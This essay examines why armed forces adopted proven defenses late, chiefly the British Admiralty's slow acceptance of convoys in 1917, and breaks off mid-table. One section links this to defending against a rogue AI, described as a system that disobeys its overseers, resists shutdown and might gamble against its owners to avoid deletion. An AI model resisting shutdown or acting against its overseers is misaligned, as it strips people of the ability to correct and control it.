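# Wartime delays in adopting proven defenses, from convoys and radar to rogue AI

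## What it means for a proven defense to be adopted late

Armed forces at war have sometimes taken months or years to use a working defense they already knew about, even while they were losing. In the best-known case, during the First World War, the British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, waited until 1917 to sail most merchant ships in convoy, while German submarines sank them in growing numbers. In 1942 the United States Navy ran no convoys along the country's Atlantic coast for the first four months of a German submarine campaign there. Several forces in the Second World War also had working radar before they had a reliable way to act on what it showed. More recent examples concern armored vehicles in Iraq and defenses against drones in Ukraine and the Gulf.

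U-boats were German submarines. In both world wars they traveled mostly on the surface and dived to hide or attack. They were slow under water and carried only a few torpedoes. A convoy is a group of merchant ships sailing together under armed escort, while in independent sailing each ship travels alone. Much of the benefit of a convoy comes from the fact that forty ships together are hardly easier to find on an ocean than one. A U-boat that would have met a stream of single ships may wait for days and see nothing. When a convoy does appear, the U-boat can sink only a few ships before the rest have passed, and it also has to deal with the escorts. A radar set sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes from aircraft or ships, which shows their distance and direction even in darkness or cloud. Only the operator at the set sees this information, so someone else has to receive the report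 and act on it.

These delays are puzzling because a threat to survival ought to remove the things that slow offices down in peacetime, such as budget rounds and jealousy between departments. In *Defeating the U-Boat*, a US Naval War College study, Breemer (2010) takes the Admiralty's refusal of convoys to show that professional military cultures can block innovation "even in circumstances of existential threat." Historians still argue about the episode.

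### Danger and habit

One view is that danger forces change because people who see they are about to lose stop defending old arrangements, funding becomes available, and superiors overrule objectors. The opposing view is that frightened people do more of what they already know how to do.

Management researchers call the second idea threat rigidity. According to the theory, individuals, groups and organizations under threat revert to familiar responses, even when those responses may not be the best ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than four decades of work on the theory, describes it as popular but underdeveloped, and calls for research into what kinds of threat produce rigidity. That is a large gap when applying the theory to war, since a bad sales quarter and a blockade are both threats. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*,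 a review for emergency planners, acknowledges that learned responses sometimes work and places the harm mainly in threats that are large, new and unforeseen.

A related school of thought puts less weight on fear. *Organizational Ecology*, a summary of that school, quotes the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who wrote in 1984 that organizations under environmental threat "seldom succeeded in making radical changes in strategy and structure." It lists mundane causes: money already sunk in assets, decision-makers' limited information, an internal political balance that nobody wants to upset, and agreements about how things are done.

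If danger forces change, delays should shrink as the danger grows, but they should lengthen if it hardens habits. If Hannan and Freeman are right, danger should make little difference to the length of delays.

The business scholar Clark Gilbert suggested in 2005 how the first two could both be right. He separated resource rigidity, the failure to change where money goes, from routine rigidity, the failure to change the procedures that use the money. In his account, a sense of threat reduces resource rigidity but increases routine rigidity. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of a later replication from the business school ESCP, gives this only partial support. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and co-authors studied German booksellers and European mobile telephone companies. They found that fear of loss reduced resource rigidity only where managers felt they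 had moderate control over events, and that the prospect of a gain could reduce it too.

The distinction is useful for navies as well as booksellers. A navy that answered rising losses by building more destroyers, but sent them on the same patrols as before, would fit Gilbert's pattern exactly. *The Victory at Sea* (Sims and Hendrick, 1920) describes something close to this. William Sims, an American admiral, reached London in April 1917 and asked Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, what he was doing about the submarines. Jellicoe replied that the navy was building destroyers and trawlers as fast as it could and using every craft it could find. Sims then asked whether there was any solution, and Jellicoe said there was none that the Admiralty could see.

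### Why a rogue AI comes into it

The choice between these expectations now also matters to some writers who ask how institutions would behave if they had to fight a rogue AI. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists being stopped. *The Problem*, an essay that urges governments to halt development of the most advanced AI, quotes a related threshold from the AI company Anthropic: an AI "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down." A system could have these abilities and remain obedient, so the word "rogue" applies only if it also disobeys.

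Adopting a defense quickly matters only if the defenders can still beat their opponent. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why an early rogue AI might be beatable. It might gamble on a small chance of success because it expected its owners to delete it, or it might overrate its own strength. Whether the defenders would then move quickly is uncertain. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* rests on the hope that people will cooperate once they face artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), and its author asks for help in judging how likely that is. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic, partly because people might not trust the friendly AI systems that could help them. Wars provide the most evidence about how institutions act when they believe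 they are running out of time, though it is disputed whether wars are a fair guide to AI.

### What counts as proven

A proven defense is a measure whose value decision-makers could see from the evidence available to them at the time. This definition excludes hindsight because most proposed defenses are no good, and it is easy afterward to pick out a rejected one that worked and call the rejection stupid. In 1917, according to Sims and Hendrick, an Admiralty department examined close to 40,000 inventions within a few months and none of them served the purpose, so an official who rejected them all unread would have made no mistakes.

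A defense counts as proven if a competent person in the decision-maker's position, with the reports available at the time, ought to have concluded that it worked. Evidence in another service's files counts for less, unless the decision-maker only had to ask for it. Success in an earlier war is not enough by itself. Convoys had protected British trade against Napoleon, but before 1914 it was reasonable to doubt that they still would, because a modern battleship could sink much of a convoy before the rest scattered over the horizon.

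On April 10, 1942, the Eastern Sea Frontier, the American headquarters responsible for defending the Atlantic coast, wrote that fighting submarines was now very different from what it had been in the First World War. Its *Submarine Activities on the Atlantic Coast* (1942) described boats that made about 20 knots on the surface, dashed in at night, attacked and left at high speed. This was a fair objection to evidence from 1917, but a much weaker one to evidence from 1940 and 1941, when the British were already running convoys against the same fast boats.

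Adoption lag is the time from the first good evidence that a defense works to its use across most of what needs protecting. Both dates are hard to fix. The Admiralty adopted convoys a century late if the evidence dates from the wars against Napoleon, but only months or a few years late if it dates from good results against submarines, depending on which results one accepts. The end date is also later than people tend to assume, because an order to adopt a defense doesn't protect anyone on the day it is signed, and the first protected ships may be a small fraction of those at sea.

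### Where a delay can sit

Adoption has five stages, and each can fail for its own reasons.

1. Recognizing the defense. The people who hold the evidence may be junior, or foreign, while their seniors are waiting for a new invention.
2. Deciding on it. One objection that nobody checks can hold up a decision, and so can several departments that each have a veto.
3. Finding the resources. The defense needs ships, steel or trained people that other urgent work also needs.
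4. Integrating it into command and training. The device arrives before the telephone lines, procedures and practice that turn its information into action.
5. Extending it to full coverage. Early success relieves the pressure to finish, and the enemy moves to whatever is still exposed.

An institution can clear the first two stages and remain stuck for a long time. The State Department's *Douglas Minutes* record a White House conference on June 23, 1942, about a program to build escort vessels. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, called the program very important, and Winston Churchill agreed. Admiral Land said it would use up steel and building berths for 100 to 150 cargo ships. Everyone there already accepted that escorts worked. They also agreed that the worst shipping shortage would come in the next six or eight months, while none of the planned escorts would arrive before early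 1943. In Hawaii on December 7, 1941, the failure came at the fourth stage, when a radar crew detected the approaching Japanese aircraft but their report led to no defense.

The fifth stage is the easiest to miss. *Admiral Ernest J. King* (Cox 2017) relates that after the first American coastal convoy sailed on May 14, 1942, losses along the coast fell quickly and the Germans shifted their main effort to the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico. Losses there fell once the Navy extended the convoys. A lag measured only to May 14 would leave out the sinkings in the Caribbean and the Gulf after that date.

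### Inertia, shortage and reasoned waiting

Institutional inertia is delay caused by an organization's habits, doctrine, incentives or divided authority. Two other kinds of delay can look the same from outside but are not inertia. One is real shortage, where the commander wants to act but lacks the means. The other is a reasoned decision to wait, where the people in charge weigh the evidence and conclude, rightly or wrongly, that acting now would waste effort or make things worse.

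A case of late adoption shows whether institutions change under pressure only if the defense was available to them. A navy that had escorts, or could have had them, and kept to its old methods is evidence on that question, while a navy that lacked escorts is evidence about shipyards.

In practice the causes are mixed, as they were on the American coast in 1942. Cox, who directs the US Navy's history office, defends King on most counts. Destroyers were scarce and mostly busy with ocean convoys, and the hundreds of small submarine chasers the Navy had built in the First World War were gone. King and his subordinates reasoned that a convoy with too few escorts would only gather targets for the U-boats. To that extent, the delay came from shortage and a reasoned decision. But King also at first turned down a British offer of small escort ships, a refusal Cox calls arguably arrogant, and the government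 for a time let coastal cities keep their lights on at night because a blackout would hurt tourism and business. Shortage cannot explain turning down ships or leaving the lights on.

To separate the causes of delay, it helps to ask what the institution did with the means it already had and whether anyone tested the reason for waiting. The belief that a weak convoy is worse than none is a claim about numbers, which a staff with sailing records can check. If the belief survives the check, waiting is reasonable. If years pass and nobody checks, the institution is waiting out of habit, however good the argument was at first. Shortages need similar scrutiny, since the same institution may have caused today's lack of escorts by a choice it made ten years earlier.

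### How grave the threat looked

Decision-makers are under existential pressure when they believe a threat could soon make them lose the war or the state. The definition requires belief because a danger they are unaware of puts no pressure on them. The three cases that writers most often compare differ greatly in how much of this pressure they involve.

In 1917, Britain's naval leaders knew that the country faced defeat. Jellicoe showed Sims a paper that put shipping losses at 536,000 tons in February and 603,000 in March, with April on course for nearly 900,000. The Germans "will win, unless we can stop these losses," Jellicoe said, and the authorities expected Britain to reach the limit of its endurance about November 1. The dialogue comes from a book that Sims, a known champion of convoys, published three years later with a professional writer's help, so the exact words should be treated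 with some caution. German planners had also thought Britain could be defeated quickly. In January 1917 they bet that U-boats could force it to submit within six months, a calculation that Havern (2020), in *Ensuring the Lifeline to Victory*, calls flawed. The men at the Admiralty feared that the Germans would be proved right, but few others did. Sims and Hendrick describe cheerful newspapers, full theaters, and members of the government who believed that the navy was hiding captured U-boats in its dockyards. The existential pressure of 1917 therefore fell on a small circle of ministers and officers, while the public showed hardly any alarm.

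The United States in 1942 suffered heavy losses without facing conquest. U-boats sank over 600 ships that year, more than 3 million tons, and Cox ranks the campaign below that of 1917. That ranking is somewhat uncertain, because General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, wrote to King on June 19, 1942, that the sinkings "threaten our entire war effort" (quoted in Sea History, 1993). But Marshall feared that America would be unable to use its strength against Germany, which was a lesser danger than a threat to America itself. He also wrote five weeks after the first coastal convoy, so his letter cannot show how much pressure the Navy felt in January.

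Before December 7, 1941, war was only a prospect for Hawaii. The Navy Department's message of November 27 began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning," and predicted a Japanese landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. It did not mention Hawaii. The Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th* summarizes testimony by Admiral Harold Stark, then head of the Navy, that he had named the places his intelligence pointed to, and that he and his advisers did not generally expect a raid on Hawaii. Admiral Turner, who drafted the message, testified that he did expect some kind of attack there but had listed only Japan's strategic objectives. Admiral Ingersoll, who also helped draft it, recalled a wish to avoid any step that might provoke Japan.

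The danger was known. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy had sent the Secretary of War a ranked list of dangers, with bombing from the air first, as the Army Pearl Harbor Board recorded in *Critical Period*. But that list was a ten-month-old forecast, while Jellicoe had a table of last month's sinkings. The failure in Hawaii is evidence of how people treat warnings, not of how they behave once they believe they are losing. Governments that have only forecasts of a rogue AI are closer to Hawaii's position than to Jellicoe's.

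## How the Admiralty came to accept convoys in 1917

Ministers and admirals had already been arguing about convoys for more than five months when Jellicoe showed Sims the table of sinkings in April 1917. Many of their minutes and memoranda survive, so historians can follow the argument closely, in places day by day. *Naval Operations* (Newbolt, 1931), the final volume of the British official history of the war at sea, prints or summarizes the main ones. Jellicoe, who made the decision, gave his recollections in *The Crisis of the Naval War* (1920). He was answering critics by then, so where his book differs from the 1917 papers, the papers are usually the better guide.

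### The case against convoys

Jellicoe still commanded the Grand Fleet, Britain's main battle fleet, when he wrote to the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, on October 30, 1916. He warned that submarines were endangering the Allied cause and that their attacks would probably get worse in the spring. Asquith brought him to London for the November 2 meeting of the War Committee, the ministers who directed the war. David Lloyd George, then war minister, asked whether he had a plan against the submarines. Jellicoe had none, and he disapproved of convoys because they offered "too big a target." Admiral Henry Oliver, the Admiralty's chief of staff, said that ships in the Mediterranean did sail under escort, but that it was unwise to send more than one at a time. The French had tried more and lost two or three. Lloyd George then proposed sending a dozen merchant ships with three warships. Jellicoe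 answered that merchant ships would never stay close enough together for a few destroyers to screen them. Walter Runciman, the trade minister, added that convoys wasted shipping because every vessel had to go at the speed of the slowest.

In Newbolt's summary, the only figure anyone at the meeting offered for any of this was the two or three French ships. A week later Runciman, the minister who thought convoys wasteful, warned the same committee that shipping would break down completely if losses continued at the same rate (*Lloyd George at War, 1916–1918*, 2009). The admirals who met on November 3 to review their methods did not discuss convoys.

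The navy had better evidence close to home. From July 26, 1916, it ran convoys between Britain and Holland, usually of four to nine merchant ships escorted by a light cruiser and four destroyers. Up to the end of January 1917 this traffic lost one ship, the *Colchester*, which the Germans took into Zeebrugge one night in September after she had failed to meet her escort. This did not prove that convoys would work in the Atlantic, because the Holland route was short and heavily escorted, and German destroyers were as great a danger on it as submarines. The method was also still in doubt at the time of the November meeting. After the loss, the local commander had tried patrolling the route instead, and he returned to escorted groups only that month. By January, though, the Admiralty had about half a year of its own results, and they did not fit what its staff now put into print.

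In an official pamphlet of January 1917, the Admiralty staff advised that "vessels should sail singly, escorted as considered necessary," and did not recommend convoys anywhere a submarine might attack. The staff reasoned that a larger group would be easier for a submarine to attack and harder for an escort to protect. They thought a submarine could stay at a distance and fire into the middle of a convoy, whereas a single armed ship of good speed could use its gun to make a surfaced submarine dive, and then outrun it.

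Anyone at the Admiralty could have questioned both parts of this reasoning. The staff considered what would happen once a submarine met a convoy, but not how seldom that would happen. The gun was useful only against a submarine on the surface. Many U-boats surfaced to attack in 1916, but Jellicoe writes that the Admiralty already knew Germany was about to begin unrestricted warfare, in which U-boats would torpedo ships from underwater without warning. Davison (2005), in *Auxillium ab Alto*, a study of the navy's officer corps, notes that this change made one of the Admiralty's key assumptions irrelevant.

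Jellicoe had become First Sea Lord in December, the month Lloyd George became prime minister. Nearly all the advice he found there was against convoys. The director of the Trade Division wrote that experience had not justified them outside the Mediterranean. Rear-Admiral Alexander Duff, whom Jellicoe had chosen to run a new Anti-Submarine Division, objected that the ships had different speeds, would lose the safety of zigzagging, and tended to straggle at night. Duff also believed that a convoy would be more dangerous than no convoy unless it had a very high proportion of escorts to ships. Jellicoe was less firmly opposed than his staff. He warned them that they might have to convoy some Atlantic trade against a German surface raider, the *Moewe*, and after reading Oliver's list of difficulties he noted that the question should come up again if necessary.

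In February the staff asked the masters of cargo steamers in the London docks how well their ships could keep station in a convoy of twelve to twenty. The masters answered unanimously that it could not be done. Their best officers had gone to the navy. Communication between bridge and engine room was crude, much of the coal was poor, and the engineers could not adjust speed by a few revolutions as warships did. The masters thought two ships, or possibly three, could sail together, but they preferred to sail alone.

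The masters were experts with sound practical reasons, and the Admiralty can hardly be blamed for listening to them. But they had been asked about a demanding kind of convoy. Jellicoe wanted short, tight columns that a few destroyers could guard, with merchant ships handled almost like battleships in a squadron. Small coal ships were already crossing the Channel that month in rough formation. A trial with ordinary ocean cargo ships would have tested the masters' opinion, but the Admiralty did not hold one until May. Jellicoe admits that the merchant crews then did far more than they had thought possible.

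### Hankey's answers

Maurice Hankey, secretary of the War Cabinet (the successor to the War Committee), wrote a paper on February 11 that addressed the objections to convoys in turn. Two days later, Lloyd George had it read to Jellicoe, Duff and Edward Carson, the minister in charge of the navy. Hankey, a former Royal Marine, claimed no practical expertise in fighting submarines. He said he had thought the objections decisive earlier in the war, but that circumstances had changed.

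Hankey answered the objection that a convoy would be a large target by arguing that U-boats would have trouble finding it. A U-boat on a shipping route could count on finding single ships, he wrote, but it could not tell when a convoy was due or which way it would go, and if it did find one it would have to fight. Shipping figures later supported a similar explanation, although Hankey did not try to calculate how much less often U-boats would meet ships. He added that the navy always used convoys for its own fleet and for its transports. Jellicoe's book partly contradicts this, since it describes troop transports crossing the submarine zone separately, each with its own escort.

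Hankey proposed training merchant crews in station-keeping. The government could take control of the crews, put naval officers among them, and teach them, as it had already taught far more complicated skills to less promising people in the army and the munitions factories. He could not know that this would work in time, but the masters were also guessing when they predicted failure, since almost none of them had tried it.

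The shipping experts worried most about delay and congestion. A convoy has to wait for its last ship to load, travels at the speed of its slowest ship, and brings many ships into port to be unloaded at once. Hankey replied that ships were already losing much time to roundabout routes and closed harbors. Import restrictions would leave the ports with less to handle, and the government's mobile labor battalions could go wherever a convoy arrived. Very fast ships could sail outside the convoys, and the rest could be grouped by approximate speed. Jellicoe later acknowledged that added safety compensates for delay when the risk is great.

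Mines were a harder problem. A convoy entering a minefield might lose several ships almost at once, whereas the first lone ship to hit a mine would reveal the field to the ships behind it. The staff also expected the Germans to mine the places where convoys gathered and broke up. Hankey suggested routes through water too deep for mines, minesweepers ahead of the convoy, and paravanes, towed devices that cut mines loose from their moorings. He thought one or two ships with paravanes might protect a line of a dozen. These measures were only a partial answer, and the staff's fear was reasonable. German submarines repeatedly mined the approach to Lerwick in Shetland once the Scandinavian convoys were using it.

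The admirals did not dispute the principles in Hankey's paper, but Newbolt explains that it read to them like an abstract statement of strategy, when their difficulty was finding the ships. Lloyd George did not press them for a considered reply, because a coming French offensive under General Nivelle soon took up his time. The War Cabinet did not return to convoys for a month, and when it asked about them in March, Jellicoe replied that the matter was under consideration. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Hankey, Maurice Pascal Alers Hankey, Baron* states that Hankey "certainly influenced" the decision to adopt convoys. That may well be true of the ministers, who had a worked-out argument from February onward, but it is harder to see any effect on the admirals before late April.

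### Destroyers, American ports and a wrong number

Hankey's weakest answer was about escorts. He wanted to move most of the anti-submarine craft from patrol to escort duty. He trusted that there would be enough of them if they were carefully organized, but he did not count them.

Jellicoe thought the navy had few destroyers to spare for convoys. The Grand Fleet had about 110, of which some 20 were always away or under repair. He would take none of them for convoys, because the German battle fleet could come out with at least 88 of its own. He judged that Harwich and Dover were already short of destroyers. Of the roughly 60 at the Nore, Portsmouth and Devonport, more than half were too old and small for the outer approaches. This left around 20 for the Atlantic side of the danger zone and 20 to 30 older ones for the Channel. That force might have been enough to escort ships on one North Atlantic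 route, possibly two.

Jellicoe writes in his book that at the end of February he had forty destroyers and sloops (small escort warships) for all general patrol and convoy work. His staff estimated that the homeward Atlantic trade would need eighty-one and the outward trade another forty-four. There were also too few cruisers or armed merchant ships to accompany convoys across the ocean, with eighteen available and about fifty needed for the homeward trade alone.

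These shortages were real, but part of the trade could still have had escorts. Jellicoe considered this in early 1917 and rejected it, because using every fast vessel to escort some ships would leave the others with no protection and their crews with nobody to rescue them. From May onward the Admiralty did almost exactly that, and Jellicoe records that ships outside the convoys had little protection, as he had feared. But the existing patrols were achieving little. *Before Convoys* (Breemer, 2022) quotes Newbolt's estimate that about two-thirds of the navy's destroyers were engaged in submarine warfare in February 1917, and that every German submarine occupied some twenty-seven British craft in hunts and patrols that very rarely succeeded. Many of these craft were trawlers and drifters that could not have escorted an Atlantic convoy, but moving destroyers from these patrols to escort duty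 would have reduced protection less than Jellicoe's argument assumed.

Newbolt puts the late-April requirement for a comprehensive system at seventy destroyers or more. The Admiralty had about 279 in home waters and could free between twenty and thirty immediately, which left it roughly forty short. But everyone now agreed that the system would take months to build, so the Admiralty did not need all seventy at the start. British yards expected to deliver about fifteen by the end of July, and American destroyers were on the way. The case for starting with part of the trade would have been just as logical in February, though much riskier without the Americans.

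American neutrality had been what Newbolt calls the dominant difficulty. International law allowed a country at war to assemble a convoy in a neutral port, but Washington could forbid or obstruct it, and on February 3 President Wilson said he hoped to stay neutral. This was a real obstacle at New York and Hampton Roads, but five of the seven ports where homeward Atlantic convoys gathered later in 1917 were outside the United States (Gibraltar, Sierra Leone, Dakar, Halifax and Sydney in Cape Breton). Neutrality gave the Admiralty good reason to postpone convoys for the largest part of the trade, but little reason not to try one from Gibraltar.

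One obstacle to convoys was the Admiralty's own inflated count of shipping. To discourage the Germans, it published weekly figures for ships entering and leaving British ports that included every repeated call by coasters and short-sea traders of 300 tons and upward. The total came to about 2,500 voyages a week in each direction, most of them unrelated to the ocean trade. Even in peacetime, British ocean-going ships of 1,600 tons and more had made fewer than 200 voyages a week each way. The Ministry of Shipping's figures now showed between 120 and 140 arrivals and departures a week in the ocean trades.

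If a convoy holds twenty ships, 2,500 voyages a week would mean 125 convoys in each direction, and 130 voyages would mean six or seven. The navy could escort six or seven with difficulty, but not 125. Commander Reginald Henderson, an officer in Duff's division, did most of the work of revising the figures with the Ministry. He also supervised the organization of the coal convoys to France, so he knew how many ships needed protection and how a convoy worked in practice.

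Accounts differ on how Henderson discovered the problem. Newbolt describes a long investigation, while Davison writes that he discovered it quite by accident. Breemer gives part of the credit to Captain Kenneth Dewar of the Operations Division, but cannot tell whether Dewar or Henderson began the work, because their accounts are curiously similar. He adds that the two men also found that the public statistics obscured how heavy the losses were. The inflated total that made escorts look impossible also made the sinkings look like a small fraction of the traffic.

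It is less clear how far the inflated number had governed the Admiralty's planning. If Jellicoe dates his estimate correctly, his staff already thought in February that eighty-one escorts would be enough for the homeward Atlantic trade. That would be far too few for 2,500 arrivals a week, so someone must have been using a smaller figure. But Duff, whose advice mattered most, told Lloyd George at the end of April that the number of ships needing convoy was more manageable than he had thought. Different divisions may have been working from different totals, in which case the Admiralty's organization was as much at fault as its arithmetic.

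### Six weeks of coal ships and four days in April

The French had been losing much of the coal that Britain shipped to them, and at their request the navy began what it called controlled sailings. Newbolt dates the start to February 7, while Jellicoe dates it to March. The colliers crossed in groups, in rough formation, from Mount's Bay to Brest and from Weymouth to Cherbourg and Le Havre. Eleven armed trawlers guarded the Brest route, and fifteen served the other two. In March the Germans sank three of the 1,200 ships that crossed.

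By the end of that month the Admiralty had about six weeks of results, which were evidence against two of its main beliefs. On the Brest route three trawlers usually accompanied convoys of up to twenty ships, so escorts did not have to match the merchant ships in number. The convoys also did not attract submarines. U-boats made nearly 200 attacks in the Channel area in March and April, and only about twenty were against the coal convoys. Night crossings could not fully explain the difference, because many of the attacks on single ships also came at night. Newbolt suggests that U-boat commanders either disliked attacking escorted groups or had trouble finding them. Duff recognized the strength of this evidence but did not think it settled the matter for the Atlantic, because a collier could cross the Channel mostly in one night, whereas an ocean convoy would spend at least two days and nights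 within reach of submarines.

Naval officers met at Longhope, in Orkney, on April 3 because of losses among ships trading with Scandinavia, and they unanimously recommended convoys. The senior officers who received their report were more doubtful. Admiral Pears at Invergordon wanted no more than four or five merchant ships under escort at a time. Admiral Nicholson at Grimsby preferred to give the more valuable ships a trawler each, send the rest alone, and keep the destroyers on patrol. Admiral Hamilton at Rosyth supported the plan, but both he and Nicholson warned that German warships would sooner or later raid the convoys. The papers reached the Admiralty on April 11. Duff accepted the proposal for the time being because summer nights on that route were short and the ships had similar speeds, and Jellicoe ordered a trial with a report every fortnight.

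After meeting Jellicoe on April 10, Sims accepted the Admiralty's opinion that ocean convoys were impossible and asked Washington for destroyers, if Newbolt is right about his first reports from London. Yet when Lloyd George raised convoys again at the War Cabinet on April 23, he cited both Sims and Admiral David Beatty, who now commanded the Grand Fleet. Jellicoe replied that the question was under consideration, that destroyers were the chief obstacle, and that the Scandinavian trial had not been altogether successful, since submarines had sunk two ships in separate convoys. The meeting went on to discuss food reserves, minelaying and a proposal to build mammoth unsinkable ships. Jellicoe later said that he had "very nearly" put convoys forward that day.

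Two days afterward the War Cabinet decided that Lloyd George should go to the Admiralty and look into its anti-submarine methods himself. On April 26 Duff sent Jellicoe a minute saying that the Admiralty must be ready to introduce a comprehensive convoy scheme at any moment. His reasons were the sudden rise in losses, the unexpected safety of the coal ships, and American entry into the war. He now expected "the certainty of a great reduction in our present losses." He attached a detailed paper on the volume of trade and the escorts needed. Jellicoe approved the minute on April 27.

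On the day he approved a comprehensive convoy system, Jellicoe also signed a memorandum warning Carson that British policy was "heading straight for disaster" and that the country would lose the war by starvation. He wanted the government to withdraw the army at Salonica, stop importing labor and cut all imports not essential to life. He mentioned convoys only in passing, as a use for the ships these measures would free, and did not mention the new system. He had agreed to try it without much confidence that it would prevent defeat.

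Lloyd George visited the Admiralty on April 30. He wrote in his minute of the visit that he was pleased to find Duff had "completely altered his view," and he gathered that Jellicoe agreed at least to an experiment. Duff was still not enamored of convoys, but the existing system had become so bad that even a mediocre replacement would do. He had calculated that he could lose three ships from every convoy and be no worse off than at present.

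### Who changed the Admiralty's mind

Lloyd George later gave a much simpler account. *The Year of Crisis*, a 1934 report in the New Zealand newspaper the Post on the third volume of his war memoirs, quotes him on the Admiralty's "stunned pessimism" and on an arithmetical mistake that he said no ordinary shipping clerk would have made. Jellicoe replied in an interview that the admirals had never opposed convoys in principle and had disagreed only about how to carry them out. He said the lack of escorts was the only reason a general system did not come much earlier.

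The documents do not fully support either man's account. In November 1916 Jellicoe had objected that a convoy was too big a target, and in January his staff had called larger groups more dangerous in themselves. More destroyers would have eased these objections to the method but not removed them. Lloyd George's version fits the dates poorly, because Duff and Jellicoe had put their agreement in writing before he arrived at the Admiralty. He had also let the subject drop for weeks after February 13. *Convoys During War* reports a more dramatic version from Admiral Reginald Custance, in which Lloyd George heard a junior officer contradict Jellicoe and Duff at a meeting and ordered convoys on the spot. Jellicoe denied this, and it is hard to reconcile with Lloyd George's own minute of April 30, which describes Duff as already converted.

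Duff wrote his minute one day after the War Cabinet decided to send Lloyd George to the Admiralty. If he knew the prime minister was coming, he had a strong reason to have an answer ready. But he could hardly have produced the attached estimates overnight, and Henderson's revised figures had come from within Duff's own division. Most likely, the Admiralty was already close to a decision and the coming visit hurried it. Newbolt also credits both the navy and the government. He calls Jellicoe's choice one of the most important of the war, and he thinks Britain was fortunate to have a civilian government able to press the navy on a technical question. Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, is harder on the admirals. He writes that Lloyd George placed a railway statistician in the Admiralty that April because none of them knew what was happening to ships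 at sea.

Duff's widow offered a different correction in April 1945, after the claim resurfaced that Lloyd George had imposed convoys on the navy. Her letter in The Spectator, *The Convoy System* (1945), distinguishes the comprehensive system her husband had proposed on April 26, 1917, from a partial one. On May 7, he wrote to the admiral at Devonport that the War Cabinet was trying to force a partial system on the Admiralty, which he thought would be "folly." According to Lady Duff, the Admiralty tried it anyway, the Germans naturally attacked the ships without escorts, and after three months the comprehensive system replaced it, largely at her husband's urging.

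She was defending her husband, but she quotes a letter written at the time, and her account of the summer agrees fairly well with Jellicoe's. She describes Duff as wanting more convoys than the politicians did. Her account also helps explain the delay, because an admiral who thought a partial system was folly and lacked the escorts for a complete one would not recommend any convoys. Jellicoe had reasoned this way early in the year. The partial system of May led to the complete one, even if Duff was right that it left the remaining ships exposed.

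Breemer mainly blames the navy's culture. He says the Admiralty obstinately refused to consider convoys seriously, and he doubts that the navy would ever have adopted them if Henderson and Dewar had not risked their careers to question the official facts. Davison likewise writes that officers resisted convoys as defensive. A navy trained to seek battle preferred hunting submarines to escorting ships. Breemer's charge fits the record from November 1916 to January 1917, when nobody seems to have checked whether groups really suffered more than single ships, though the navy could have studied the Dutch convoys. From February the charge is too strong. The Admiralty was running the coal convoys, it approved the Scandinavian trial within weeks of the Longhope report, and Duff's own division was correcting the figures.

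The Admiralty papers are poor evidence of whether officers disliked convoys because they seemed passive. A minute records the reasons an officer chose to give his colleagues. No one in the Admiralty would have written that he opposed convoys because they were dull or because a prime minister had suggested them, and he may not have recognized such a motive in himself. "Under consideration" could mean that Henderson was busy with his tables or that Jellicoe wanted to be left alone. The papers are good evidence of what people knew on a given date and who agreed to what, which is enough to show that some objections went untested when a test was possible. Memoirs say more about motive, but Newbolt warned that a memory is "repainted year after year by touches imperceptible to the artist," and by 1934 Lloyd George and Jellicoe were recalling events from seventeen years earlier.

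### From the order to the last convoys

After Jellicoe approved the minute, preparations moved quickly. Six American destroyers reached Queenstown, in the south of Ireland, on May 4, and twelve more followed by May 24. Naval officers went to Gibraltar to gather a trial convoy and teach the ships' masters how it would work. On May 17 a committee of four officers and N. A. Leslie of the Ministry of Shipping met to design the whole convoy system, and the trial convoy arrived safely soon after. The first homeward Atlantic convoy sailed on May 24, nearly two weeks before the committee finished its report.

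Much of the work was on shore. A new convoy section in the Admiralty, at first of about ten officers, controlled the assembly of every convoy, while Leslie coordinated assembly with loading and unloading. Each assembly port had an officer to collect the ships, check their equipment and give the masters their orders. A commodore sailed with every convoy to direct the merchant ships. The navy found cruisers for the ocean passage by drawing ships from the blockade of Germany and putting six-inch guns on fast cargo vessels. None of this existed in April, so even an admiral who believed in convoys at the start of the year could not have had them running within a week.

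In a 1933 letter that Davison quotes, Leslie compared the Board of Admiralty to the son in the Bible who was told to work in the vineyard, answered "I go," and did not go. The dates for May show a fast start, but his complaint is more plausible for the months that followed. By July the navy had thirty-three destroyers, eleven of them American, and ten sloops escorting Atlantic convoys, and it estimated that it needed another thirty-three vessels to complete the homeward system. It declined to take any more destroyers from the Grand Fleet because the German fleet was still in port and might come out. Coverage of the homeward Atlantic trade therefore grew in steps, from about 40 percent to 60, then 80, then all of it. Outward convoys were running by September.

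In the Mediterranean, Vice-Admiral Gough-Calthorpe was the obstacle to convoys. He preferred what he called "an increased and unceasing offensive," and put his main effort into a barrage across the U-boats' exit route. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Capros Not Convoy* (1956) relates that he viewed convoys with distaste, and that they began there only in November 1917, on the Admiralty's order and after heavy sinkings. By then he could not have doubted that convoys worked elsewhere. His resistance, months after the Admiralty itself had changed its mind, is the clearest sign of habit in the whole episode.

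The Scandinavian convoys suffered the attacks that Hamilton and Nicholson had warned of in April. On October 17 two German light cruisers sank both escorting destroyers and nine of twelve merchant ships, and on December 12 German destroyers sank all six ships of another convoy. The navy kept the convoys but made them larger and less frequent, sailing them from Methil, in the Firth of Forth, so that it could give each one stronger cover.

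Jellicoe's approval came nine months after the first Dutch convoy, but only four weeks after the end of March, when six weeks of figures from the coal trade were available. Four weeks is quick for any large organization. The table measures from the start of unrestricted warfare, a fixed date between the two, when the danger became acute. More of the delay came after the decision than before it.

| Date | Step | Days since February 1, 1917 | Stage of adoption |
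|---|---|---:|---|
| February 1, 1917 | Germany begins unrestricted submarine warfare | 0 | Starting point |
| February 7 | Controlled sailings begin in the French coal trade (Newbolt's date) | 6 | Recognizing |
| February 13 | Lloyd George puts Hankey's paper to Jellicoe and Duff | 12 | Recognizing |
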